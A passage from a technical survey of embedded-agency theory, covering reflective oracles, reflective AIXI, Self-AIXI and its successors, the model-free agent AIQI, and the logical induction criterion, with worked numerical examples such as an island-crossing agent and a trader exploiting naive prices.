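Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use such an oracle to define reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are all the distributions defined by programs with access to the oracle. The mixture of these hypotheses must dominate each of them and also be one of them.

The second requirement takes some care because a mixture predicts the next symbol by dividing the probability of the lengthened history by the probability of the history so far. With simplicity weights that sum to less than 1, the program can approach both quantities only from below, and their ratio may not be approachable from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* solves this with a program that contains a description of itself. The program approaches the numerator from below and, for the denominator, queries the oracle for the probability that its own completed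 version gave to the history so far. The oracle works from the program's description, so the program never has to run itself. The completed program belongs to the class and dominates every hypothesis in it.

A world can therefore contain the predictor and be designed to contradict its forecasts. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor consider a world that runs the reflective predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. This world is an oracle program, so it is one of the hypotheses, and the predictor's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities. Each bit has probability one half, for the same reason as in the self-contradicting program.

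The agent can also choose the best action using only programs that can call the oracle. For two actions whose expected rewards are *u*₁ and *u*₀, both between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, then asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds ½. If the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle is certain to answer yes and the agent takes the first action. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but the agent does equally well with either action. An ordinary program that compares two quantities by ever closer approximations would never finish if they were equal.

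*Reflective AIXI* combines the mixture with this rule. Its policy is an oracle program, so when a computable world contains several reflective AIXIs, each agent's hypothesis class includes the environment it faces. Reflective AIXI therefore has the grain of truth that AIXI lacks. It does not get this by considering only a small set of possible opponents, because its hypothesis class also contains every computable environment.

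### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure for doing so. It lists all possible queries and, at stage *k*, assigns an answer to each of the first *k*, choosing probabilities from a grid with spacing 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps to check whether the answers already violate the conditions. If they don't, it extends them to the next stage. If no extension works, it backtracks and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the procedure can return to any stage only finitely often, and its answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle.

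This oracle is limit computable, and so is the optimal behaviour of agents that use it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm, though a randomized one. Leike and Hutter could achieve limit computability for standard AIXI only by accepting slightly suboptimal actions, so the larger hypothesis class made the exactly optimal agent easier to approximate. Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to decide in general whether other programs halt, because the random answers and reassigned probabilities hide too much information.

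### What a grain of truth guarantees

A grain of truth guarantees good predictions of what will actually happen, but an agent can predict perfectly and still act badly. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Suppose neither player knows the rules, and each is nearly certain that departing from its own fixed habit will lead to zero reward forever. One player follows a fixed sequence of heads and tails, and the other always shows the same side. Each learns to predict the other but keeps to its habit, so they never reach an equilibrium. Their priors cause this failure, and the definition of reflective AIXI does not exclude such priors.

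One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to correct bad priors. If every player uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1. The players need not know the game at first, or even that there are other players. Their policies are limit computable.

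The other remedy is to assume that the players know the game. Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, ordinary Bayesian players then come close to equilibrium in repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* says that this claim lacked a proper proof and supplies one. It constructs a mixture over all oracle-computable policies, which each player uses as a model of every opponent. It then shows that the best response to this model is also oracle-computable. The paper also extends the theory from binary choices to any finite set of actions.

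Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. John Nachbar had proved that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of policies can meet all four of these conditions: the players learn to predict each other; the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions; every player has a nearly best response in the class; and for every randomizing policy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some minimum probability. The reflective class violates the last condition because it contains a policy that, at step *t*, queries the oracle about what the *t*-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore takes, at some step, an action that this policy never takes.

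Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. A rational player of matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. If someone shifts the rewards by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomizing and one of them becomes exploitable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* replies that its class is countable, so it leaves out almost all such shifts, and that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two expected rewards are exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it shows that much of the players' coordination comes from their shared oracle.

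### Learning part of a world

These guarantees assume that the true world, or at least each player's view of it, belongs to the class. Kusum asks what the reflective predictor can learn when only part of the world follows a computable rule and the rest is arbitrary. In the simplest case, the copying world, every even bit repeats the bit before it and an adversary chooses the odd bits.

The proof compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis built partly from the predictor's own forecasts. This hypothesis gives probability 1 to the copied bit at even positions and makes the same forecast as the predictor at odd positions. It belongs to the class because any oracle program can access the predictor's forecasts. Its description needs only the copying rule and some fixed instructions, which together take *n* bits.

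By dominance, the reflective predictor gives any sequence at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the comparison hypothesis gives it. The forecasts at odd positions are identical, so they cancel, which leaves

$$\prod_{t\ \text{even}}\xi^O(\text{correct bit at }t)\;\ge\;2^{-n}$$

The predictor can therefore make only a limited number of poor forecasts at even positions, however the adversary behaves. If *n* is 30, the limits are as follows:

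| Probability given to the correct bit | Loss each time, in bits | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | at least 1 | 30 |
| 0.9 or less | at least 0.152 | 197 |
| 0.99 or less | at least 0.0145 | 2,069 |

The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its forecasts are only limit computable. A hypothesis that uses these forecasts at odd positions need not be in Solomonoff's hypothesis class, so dominance over it is not guaranteed.

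Kusum extends the method to *incomplete models*, which constrain the probabilities without fixing them. One such model might state that the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after certain histories, and leave everything else open. The idea of treating an incomplete model as a whole set of probability distributions comes from Kosoy, who in 2017 constructed a special forecaster for such models. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor already does the job when computable lower and upper bounds define the model. The comparison hypothesis now follows the predictor wherever its forecast lies within the bounds, and otherwise moves the forecast to the nearest bound. If *d*_t is the distance by which the predictor's forecast lies outside the bounds at step *t*, then

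$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^{\,2}\Big]\le\frac{n\ln 2}{2}$$

for every probability distribution that respects the bounds, where *n* is again the length of the description. With *n* equal to 30, the expected number of steps on which the forecast strays by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,040.

This covers rules that involve chance, which remain an open problem for the normalized version of ordinary Solomonoff induction. It also fixes the fault in joint AIXI's predictions. Given a sequence of actions and percepts in which a computable environment generates the percepts, the reflective predictor learns to predict the percepts, whatever the source of the actions. As with other mixtures, though, its predictions about untried actions may stay wrong.

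Kusum also proves that the predictor is *calibrated*. Roughly, when it gives bits a probability near 70 per cent of being 1, about 70 per cent of them turn out to be 1. This holds for every sequence, whatever its source, provided that the predictor keeps making forecasts in the range being tested. The proof uses a comparison hypothesis that shifts the predictor's forecasts slightly up or down whenever they fall in that range. If those forecasts were too low on average, the hypothesis that shifts them up would outperform the predictor by an unbounded margin, which would contradict dominance.

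Forecasts near the ends of the range should count for less, so that the range has no sharp cutoff. An adversary might see every forecast and always produce the less likely bit. The forecasts must then approach one half, since they would otherwise be visibly biased. But the next bit is always 0 when the forecast is slightly above one half and 1 when it is slightly below, so a sharp division at one half would make the predictor look badly wrong on both sides.

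### Unlimited computation

Reflective AIXI meets one demand of embeddedness, that the world may contain reasoners as strong as the agent, by giving the agent and those reasoners unlimited computing power. The agent is not smaller than its world in any relevant sense, and it never has to act before it has finished thinking. Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that already works out everything its beliefs imply has nothing to gain from faster code.

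Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* defends the idealization on the grounds that if a problem of embedded agents persists when they have unlimited computation, then limited computation is not its cause. The defence works for the problem it addresses, because the theory shows that agents can model equally powerful agents without contradiction. The theory leaves open whether agents with limited resources would approach this behaviour as their resources grow.

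*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* partly connects reflective oracles to real reasoners. When people think about what others think of them, the chain of reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But the theorems about several agents require all of them to use the same oracle, an assumption the paper acknowledges is hard to justify. The paper describes it as more plausible for a single agent that models itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture. A lone learner can also use an oracle in a world that has none, because its hypothesis class includes all computable environments.

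More computation would not identify which part of the world is the agent. The decision rule in *Reflective Oracles* needs a program that specifies what would happen if the agent's output were 0 or 1. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano assume that this program is available, which means someone has already marked the agent's place in the world. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses likewise take its actions as inputs. One of them may describe a machine that runs reflective AIXI's own program, but the theory does not identify that machine's outputs with the actions the agent is about to choose.

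## The view that an agent should predict its own actions: Self-AIXI and its successors

Reflective AIXI can model agents as strong as itself, but like AIXI, it plans its own actions. In several other AIXI variants, the agent chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour, just as it predicts its percepts.

### Planning one step and predicting the rest

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined an agent of this kind and named it Self-AIXI. The aim was efficiency rather than embeddedness. AIXI searches through every possible future at each step and starts again when the next percept arrives. Game-playing programs such as MuZero waste less effort because they train a network to predict the moves their search selects, so the next search starts from better guesses. Self-AIXI idealizes this method.

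It has two mixtures. The first, ξ, is a mixture of environments like AIXI's, and percepts change its weights. The second, ζ, is a mixture of policies. Each policy in it is a hypothesis about the rule that the agent itself follows, and the agent's own actions change the weights. After history *h*, the agent takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

*Q* is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes *a* now, its later actions follow the predictions of ζ, and its percepts follow the predictions of ξ. AIXI maximizes the same quantity, except that it assumes every later action will be the best one. Both agents count rewards over an unlimited future, so Self-AIXI is not short-sighted.

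Self-AIXI can improve even if ζ initially predicts that it will act poorly. The action it picks is at least as good, by its own estimate, as the average of the actions ζ predicted. That action then enters the history, and ζ learns from it. Once ζ has learned to predict an agent that always makes such one-step improvements, the estimated values already include them, so picking the best action amounts to looking two steps ahead. Repeating this extends the effective horizon further. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

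### What the convergence result assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value under the environment mixture converges to AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof has two steps, each of which requires an assumption.

The first step is to show that ζ learns to predict the agent's actual policy, which follows from the usual learning theorem if the policy class contains that policy. The best action can then be only slightly better than what ζ predicts, because ζ predicts that the agent will take it. β denotes the remaining one-step gain.

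The second step goes from "no single change of action would help much" to "no change of policy would help much". Let Δ be the shortfall, the difference between the best achievable value and the value of the policy that the agent predicts for itself. The shortfall now is at most β plus the discounted shortfall at the next step, after whichever action makes that next shortfall largest. Catt and colleagues assume that this largest shortfall is on average at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. They call a policy that meets this condition *sensible off-policy*. The average shortfall then satisfies

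$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\le\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.018. As α approaches 1/9, the denominator approaches zero and the bound becomes useless.

These results concern the agent's own beliefs. To show that Self-AIXI also matches AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues further assume that ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over, though Self-AIXI's history may contain little evidence about this.

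Catt and colleagues give no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's policy. Adding the policy to the class changes ζ, which changes the policy, so the grain-of-truth problem returns. Self-AIXI faces this problem even when it is alone in a computable world, where AIXI does not. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and Meulemans and colleagues both showed in 2025 that reflective oracles solve it.

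The off-policy condition is more troublesome. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds except for some exotic hypothesis classes. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion".

### One mixture or two

Self-AIXI is still dualistic. Its beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent, so it learns nothing about the world from its own actions. Wyeth proposes *self-reflective AIXI*, which has a single mixture ρ over universes that can query a reflective oracle. It chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ρ, given the history and that action. Like joint AIXI, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in, but it predicts its later actions instead of planning them, because something in the world might interfere with them. The oracle ensures that the agent's policy is in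 its hypothesis class, so the agent learns to predict what happens.

Wyeth gives a short argument that the choice between joint and separate mixtures matters less than it seems. Suppose the separate mixtures ξ and ζ also range over oracle programs, and write ξ^ζ for the universe in which ζ generates the actions and ξ the percepts. A single oracle program can run this universe, so it is one of the hypotheses in ρ, and ρ dominates it. In the other direction, the percept predictions of ρ define an environment, and its action predictions define a policy. Each belongs to the corresponding separate class, so ξ dominates the first and ζ dominates the second. Multiplying the two inequalities shows that ξ^ζ dominates ρ. For some positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ and every history *h*,

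$$\rho(h)\ge c_1\,\xi^\zeta(h),\qquad \xi^\zeta(h)\ge c_2\,\rho(h)$$

Suppose the program for ξ^ζ takes 20 bits to describe, and the environment and policy extracted from ρ take 15 bits each. Then, however long the history, ρ's total prediction loss exceeds the separate pair's by at most 20 bits, and the pair's exceeds ρ's by at most 30 bits. Wyeth concludes that the two approaches differ only in inductive bias. An agent with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not. The argument needs the oracle, and nobody has proved the equivalence for ordinary mixtures. The failure of joint AIXI's predictions is evidence against it.

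Even with the oracle, the argument does not show that the two agents would act alike. The constants limit how much the predictors can disagree along any one history. An action that the agent considers but never takes starts a new history at every step, so the predictors can disagree about it forever. Suppose both assign such an action a probability of 1 in 10,000, but one assigns a probability of 0.9 to a reward after it and the other assigns 0.1. Their probabilities for the action followed by the reward differ by only a factor of nine. That is well within the limits above, but the disagreement about the reward could easily change which action looks best.

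Untried actions also matter for an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of what it will do. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero when it considers taking the five-dollar bill. But its estimate for taking the five depends on hypotheses under which it does so, even though it almost certainly won't. Wyeth leaves open what happens as such probabilities approach zero.

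### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the danger of self-prediction with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent lives on an island and would prefer to live on a neighbouring one. It swims well enough to cross, but once in the water it could also let itself sink.

Suppose each day on the first island gives reward 0.8, each day from the crossing onwards gives 1, and each day after drowning gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9 per day, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.8 is worth 0.8. The agent still earns 0.8 on the day it jumps, and it swims or sinks the next day.

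An agent that plans ahead assumes it will swim. It values the jump at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, which is more than the 0.8 from staying, so it jumps. An agent that predicts its later actions and gives itself a 70 per cent chance of swimming values the jump at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.71, so it stays. It would jump only if it gave itself more than an 80 per cent chance of swimming.

This agent is wrong about what it would do in the water. There, it would compare swimming, worth 1, with sinking, worth 0, and would swim. It can predict everything that actually happens perfectly and still never correct this mistake, because the hypothesis that it would swim and the hypothesis that it would sink both predict that it stays on land. Each day there leaves their weights at 0.7 and 0.3.

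The example also violates the off-policy condition. After staying, the agent's shortfall is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. After jumping, it would be 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, which is 1.67 times as large. With a discount factor of 0.9, the condition requires this ratio to be less than 1.11.

As Wyeth notes, AIXI can miss opportunities in a similar way if it wrongly believes that the water is deadly. Self-distrust is more jarring because the designer could have removed it by making the agent plan. But a planning agent assumes that it will carry out its plan. If cold water made the agent lose control and sink 30 per cent of the time, the jump would be worth only 0.71, and the planner would still jump. An agent that predicts its own actions can foresee such failures, but it will sometimes predict failures that would not occur.

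### A theorem about self-trust that failed

Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust removes the problem. The proposed theorem applies when the true environment is deterministic and ρ gives at least 1 − δ of its weight to the universe that pairs this environment with the agent's actual policy. For any chosen margin, a small enough δ would then put the agent's value within that margin of the best possible.

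The idea behind the theorem is sound in the limiting case of certainty. Suppose an agent knows its environment and knows what it would do after every possible action, including those it never takes. If each of its choices is the best one given its later choices, then its whole policy is optimal. The theorem was meant to extend this result to agents that are only nearly certain.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The error is in the proof's first lemma, which was supposed to show that the agent never badly underestimates an action. The proof expands the value of the agent's policy step by step, each time replacing the agent's own choice with a maximum over all actions. This would work if the agent's estimates were accurate for every action, but self-trust makes them accurate only for actions the agent might take. Its estimates for other actions can be far too low.

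The islands example shows how serious the gap is. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the agent's weight is on the correct universe, in which it stays on land. That universe gives the jump probability zero, so when the agent considers jumping, it discards this universe and estimates the jump's value only from the universes that hold the remaining 0.1 per cent. If those universes predict that it sinks, the jump looks worth only 0.08, and the agent stays, as the correct universe predicted. The result is the same if the correct universe has 99.9999 per cent of the weight. Wyeth suggests that a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

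An agent with separate mixtures can avoid this version of the trap if it does not treat the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. It then stays confident that it would swim even when it considers jumping, so it jumps. If it does treat the action as evidence, it can lose that confidence as before. Wyeth points out that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these Self-AIXI does.

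### Beliefs about universes and a dial for planning

Meulemans and colleagues (November 2025) develop the joint approach into a general framework called Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Their agents also have a mixture ρ over universes and update it on both actions and percepts. An agent's *self-model* consists of ρ's predictions of its next action, and its environment model consists of ρ's predictions of the next percept. Because both models come from the same hypotheses, the agent's choice can be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

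The framework includes agents that plan any number of steps. If *V*_ρ(*h*) is the value that the agent expects when its own actions follow the self-model, a *k-step planner* picks the action that maximizes

$$Q^1_\rho(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho(e\mid ha)}\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma V_\rho(hae)\bigr]$$

$$Q^k_\rho(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho(e\mid ha)}\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\bigr]$$

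Here *r* is the reward in the percept *e*, and *k* is the number of upcoming actions the agent treats as under its control. This is the rule of self-reflective AIXI when *k* is 1 and the mixture is built from a reflective oracle. If *k* is unlimited, the agent plans all its actions and doesn't use its self-model.

In this framework, the truth the agent tries to learn oddly depends on the agent's own prior. The true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on its prior and its planning method. Changing either one changes the universe the agent has to predict, whereas changing AIXI's prior leaves the true environment unchanged.

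### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles give these agents a grain of truth. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions only about the mixture ρ, such as whether ρ gives the next bit a probability greater than 0.7 after a certain history. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random only when the probability exactly equals the threshold. The mixture ρ is itself an average over programs that can query this oracle. They prove that a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but they do not know whether it is unique.

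Ten questions with suitable thresholds are enough to locate the probability of one bit to within a thousandth. The two constructions differ as follows:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | the output of any oracle program | the next bit predicted by one mixture |
| Programs that stall without output | the oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 as it likes | their missing probability does not count |
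| Priors | agents can have different priors | all agents share one prior |
| Oracle calls | unlimited | limited for each bit of output |
| Planning | exact, over an unlimited future | approximate, over a finite number of steps |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original mixture because stalled programs add nothing arbitrary to its predictions. This advantage is modest, since a predictor built from a reflective oracle still converges to the truth, with the same kind of bound on its total loss, in any universe whose program keeps producing output.

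The inductor has greater drawbacks. Each program must fix a limit on its oracle calls in advance, because the existence proof requires it. Computing the exact value of even a one-step choice can require infinitely many calls, so the agents in this version can only approximate it, though they can increase their precision and planning horizon over time. The shared prior is a strong assumption about agents with different origins, much like the shared oracle that reflective agents need.

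### What the framework requires of an embedded agent

Meulemans and colleagues state what a theory of this type should deliver. It should specify a class of policies, a class of environments, a class of universes and a prior over the universes, such that:

1. the policies include every computable policy;
2. the environments include every computable environment;
3. the universes include every computable universe;
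4. pairing any of the policies with any of the environments gives one of the universes;
5. one of the policies belongs to an agent that optimizes, fully or approximately, under the mixture of those universes.

For worlds with several agents, they add that when some agents' policies are fixed, the others must still face an environment that the theory covers. They also want the theory to include no more uncomputable universes than these conditions require. Joint AIXI fails to meet the conditions because its class of universes excludes those that contain it. Both oracle constructions meet them, though the one that uses the inductor does so with approximate planners.

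These conditions concern which worlds the agent can represent. They do not require it to act well, and a one-step planner that stays on the first island forever can satisfy all five.

The convergence theorems have a similar weakness. They show that fully planning agents, and planners whose horizons grow without limit, approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs and those beliefs are nearly correct about what happens. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, such as those of the habit-bound players of matching pennies, is an equilibrium of this kind under some beliefs.

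### Why no fixed horizon is enough

Planning two steps ahead solves the simplest version of sink or swim, because the agent then chooses the jump and the swim together. A longer crossing brings the problem back. Suppose the agent has to decide at every stroke whether to keep swimming, and the crossing is quick enough for discounting during it to be negligible. A one-step planner then jumps only if it gives itself more than an 80 per cent chance of finishing. If it treats the strokes as independent, its chances are as follows:

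| Predicted chance of continuing at each stroke | 1 stroke | 10 strokes | 50 strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With 99 per cent trust at each stroke, the agent attempts the ten-stroke crossing but not the fifty-stroke one. To attempt the longer crossing, it would have to plan 29 steps, the jump and the first 28 strokes, and predict only the last 22 strokes. For any fixed planning horizon, some crossings are too long for the agent to attempt.

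Meulemans and colleagues prove that universal mixtures do not prevent such failures. For every fixed *k*, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for measuring program length such that a *k*-step planner never converges to the best policy under its own mixture, even though it has a grain of truth. The theorem holds with any oracle or none and covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes the conjecture that only exotic hypothesis classes violate the off-policy condition.

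The proof chooses the universal machine so that the agent's mixture is nearly correct about the environment from the start. On the relevant histories, the mixture also predicts with near-certainty that the agent will choose an action labelled "up". The failure therefore comes from the agent's beliefs about its own actions. Because the theorem relies on a specially chosen machine, it leaves open whether more natural choices would cause the same failure, but it does rule out any general proof that a simplicity prior is enough to prevent it.

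An agent whose horizon grows without limit does not need the off-policy condition. In the islands example, it jumps by the time its horizon reaches 29 steps. But it avoids the condition by gradually returning to AIXI's assumption that it controls its future actions.

### Replacing the world model too

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, fix Self-AIXI by adding random exploration rather than longer planning. At each step, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ. If there are two actions and τ is 0.01, each action has a probability of at least 0.005 at every step, and any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8 million. The agent's normal behaviour now includes short plans it would otherwise never try, so predictions that become accurate on its actual history must also become accurate about those plans. Rewards beyond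 the end of the plan matter little because of discounting. Assuming a grain of truth but not the off-policy condition, Kim and Lee prove that the agent's value eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable, and that the margin shrinks as τ does.

On the islands, this agent jumps by accident about once in 200 days and then almost always swims. The drawback is that it also tries actions that really are fatal. If a fatal action is available every day, the agent will eventually take it. The theorem still holds in that case because its benchmark is the best that any agent could do from the present situation, and no agent could do better once this one is dead.

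Kim and Lee then remove the environment model. Their agent, AIQI, uses a mixture of hypotheses that predict only its *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. It predicts the return for each possible action without simulating any percepts or later actions. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it sometimes explores at random.

The main technical difficulty is that the agent learns each return only after the rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore rotates among many predictors, each given past returns only at widely spaced steps. To come within 0.1 of the best value with a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough to predict returns over 66 steps, round them down to a multiple of 0.001, space them at least 104 steps apart, and explore on at most one step in a thousand. With these settings and a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle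 can supply, AIQI eventually performs that well with probability one in every environment in the class.

Prediction can thus replace both AIXI's search and its explicit model of the world, if the agent generates its own experience and keeps exploring. But AIXI's model also lets it learn to act optimally from a history that another policy produced, whenever some agent could do so. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes can't, because its predictions describe the returns of whichever policy produced the history. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of a swimmer who jumped many times, starting afresh each time, and sank on half of the attempts. It would value the jump at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 and stay on land. From the same records, AIXI could learn what happens to those who keep swimming, value the jump at 0.98, and cross.

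## The view that the ideal must reason within limits: logical induction

Reflective AIXI and its self-predicting successors rely on an oracle to work out what their beliefs imply. A reasoner that is part of a computable world has no such oracle and must often act before it has worked out those implications. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for the beliefs of such a reasoner and gives a program that meets it.

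### Uncertainty about what follows

An agent that knows exactly which program a computer is running, and on what input, may still be unsure of the output. Bayesian theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, which only further thinking can remove. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as likely as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

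An embedded agent needs probabilities for such facts all the time, because the behaviour of other programs and its own next action are results of computations it has not finished. Philosophers and mathematicians had been listing properties that these probabilities should have since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen and noted that no method has them all. For instance, no computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can also become certain of every true statement of the form "for every number, ..." as it checks more and more cases. They required only that a program can compute the beliefs and that no efficient gambler can exploit them. From these two properties they derived ten of the others.

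### The criterion

A *deductive process* is a program that publishes proved sentences, a finite batch each day. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a probability of 75 per cent. A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, including that day's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

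Some sentences never receive a proof or a disproof, so the definition needs a way to value shares that never pay out. A *plausible world* on day *n* marks every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything the deductive process has published so far. A trader *exploits* the prices if the set

$$\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Bigr\}$$

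has a lower bound but no upper bound. *T*ᵢ is the trade on day *i*, including the cash that changes hands, and 𝕎(...) is what the trader's total holdings are worth if 𝕎 is the real world. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. In other words, no such trader can make unlimited plausible gains while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

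Under this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would merely estimate provability. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets unprovable sentences keep prices above zero and makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

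The criterion relaxes an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if your beliefs break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bookmaker, because a bookmaker can exploit any logical fact the reasoner doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker who computes efficiently can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

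### How a trader corrects a price

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Sentence φₙ states that it does so on input *n*. Anyone can write φₙ down at once, but proving it means running the program, so the proof appears only on day 2*n*. A naive reasoner prices each sentence at $0.60 until its proof appears. A trader buys one share of the newest sentence, waits for the proof, collects $1 and buys again.

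| Day | Shares paid out | Profit from them | New purchase | Worst plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.00 | φ₁ | −$0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | $0.40 | φ₂ | −$0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | $0.80 | φ₄ | $0.20 |
| 8 | 3 | $1.20 | φ₈ | $0.60 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $4.00 | φ₁₀₂₄ | $3.40 |

The trader never risks more than 60 cents and its profit has no limit, so the naive reasoner is not a logical inductor. The profit grows very slowly, but the criterion sets no minimum rate of growth.

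In a logical inductor, trading moves the price. Suppose that at price *p* our trader now buys 0.95 − *p* shares of the newest sentence, while a rival that trusts the old price sells *p* − 0.60 shares. Their orders balance at 0.775. When the proof appears, the rival loses 22.5 cents on each share it sold. If it has a fixed budget, it must trade less as the money runs out. Once it can afford only a tenth of its usual trades, the balancing price is about 0.92, and when it is bankrupt the price is 0.95. Other traders, willing to buy at up to 0.99 or 0.999, push the price towards 1.

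### The algorithm

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues runs this contest among all efficient traders at once. On day *n* it goes through four steps.

1. It lists the first *n* traders. Each is a program with a polynomial time limit, and a program that overruns its limit makes no trade.
2. It caps their losses. For trader *k* and each whole number of dollars *b*, it makes a version of the trader whose trades shrink whenever they could leave it more than *b* dollars down in some plausible world.
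3. It adds all these versions together, each with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader can never lose more than $2, and it exploits the prices if any single efficient trader does.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for that day would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The combined trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the prices.

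Suitable prices always exist for step 4. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because every strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at a dollar and sells only sentences priced at zero, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until one comes close enough.

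Continuity is essential because a sentence can state, for example, that its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader has to taper off its buying before it starts selling, so at some price in between it does neither. Continuity serves the same purpose here as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

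### What follows from the criterion

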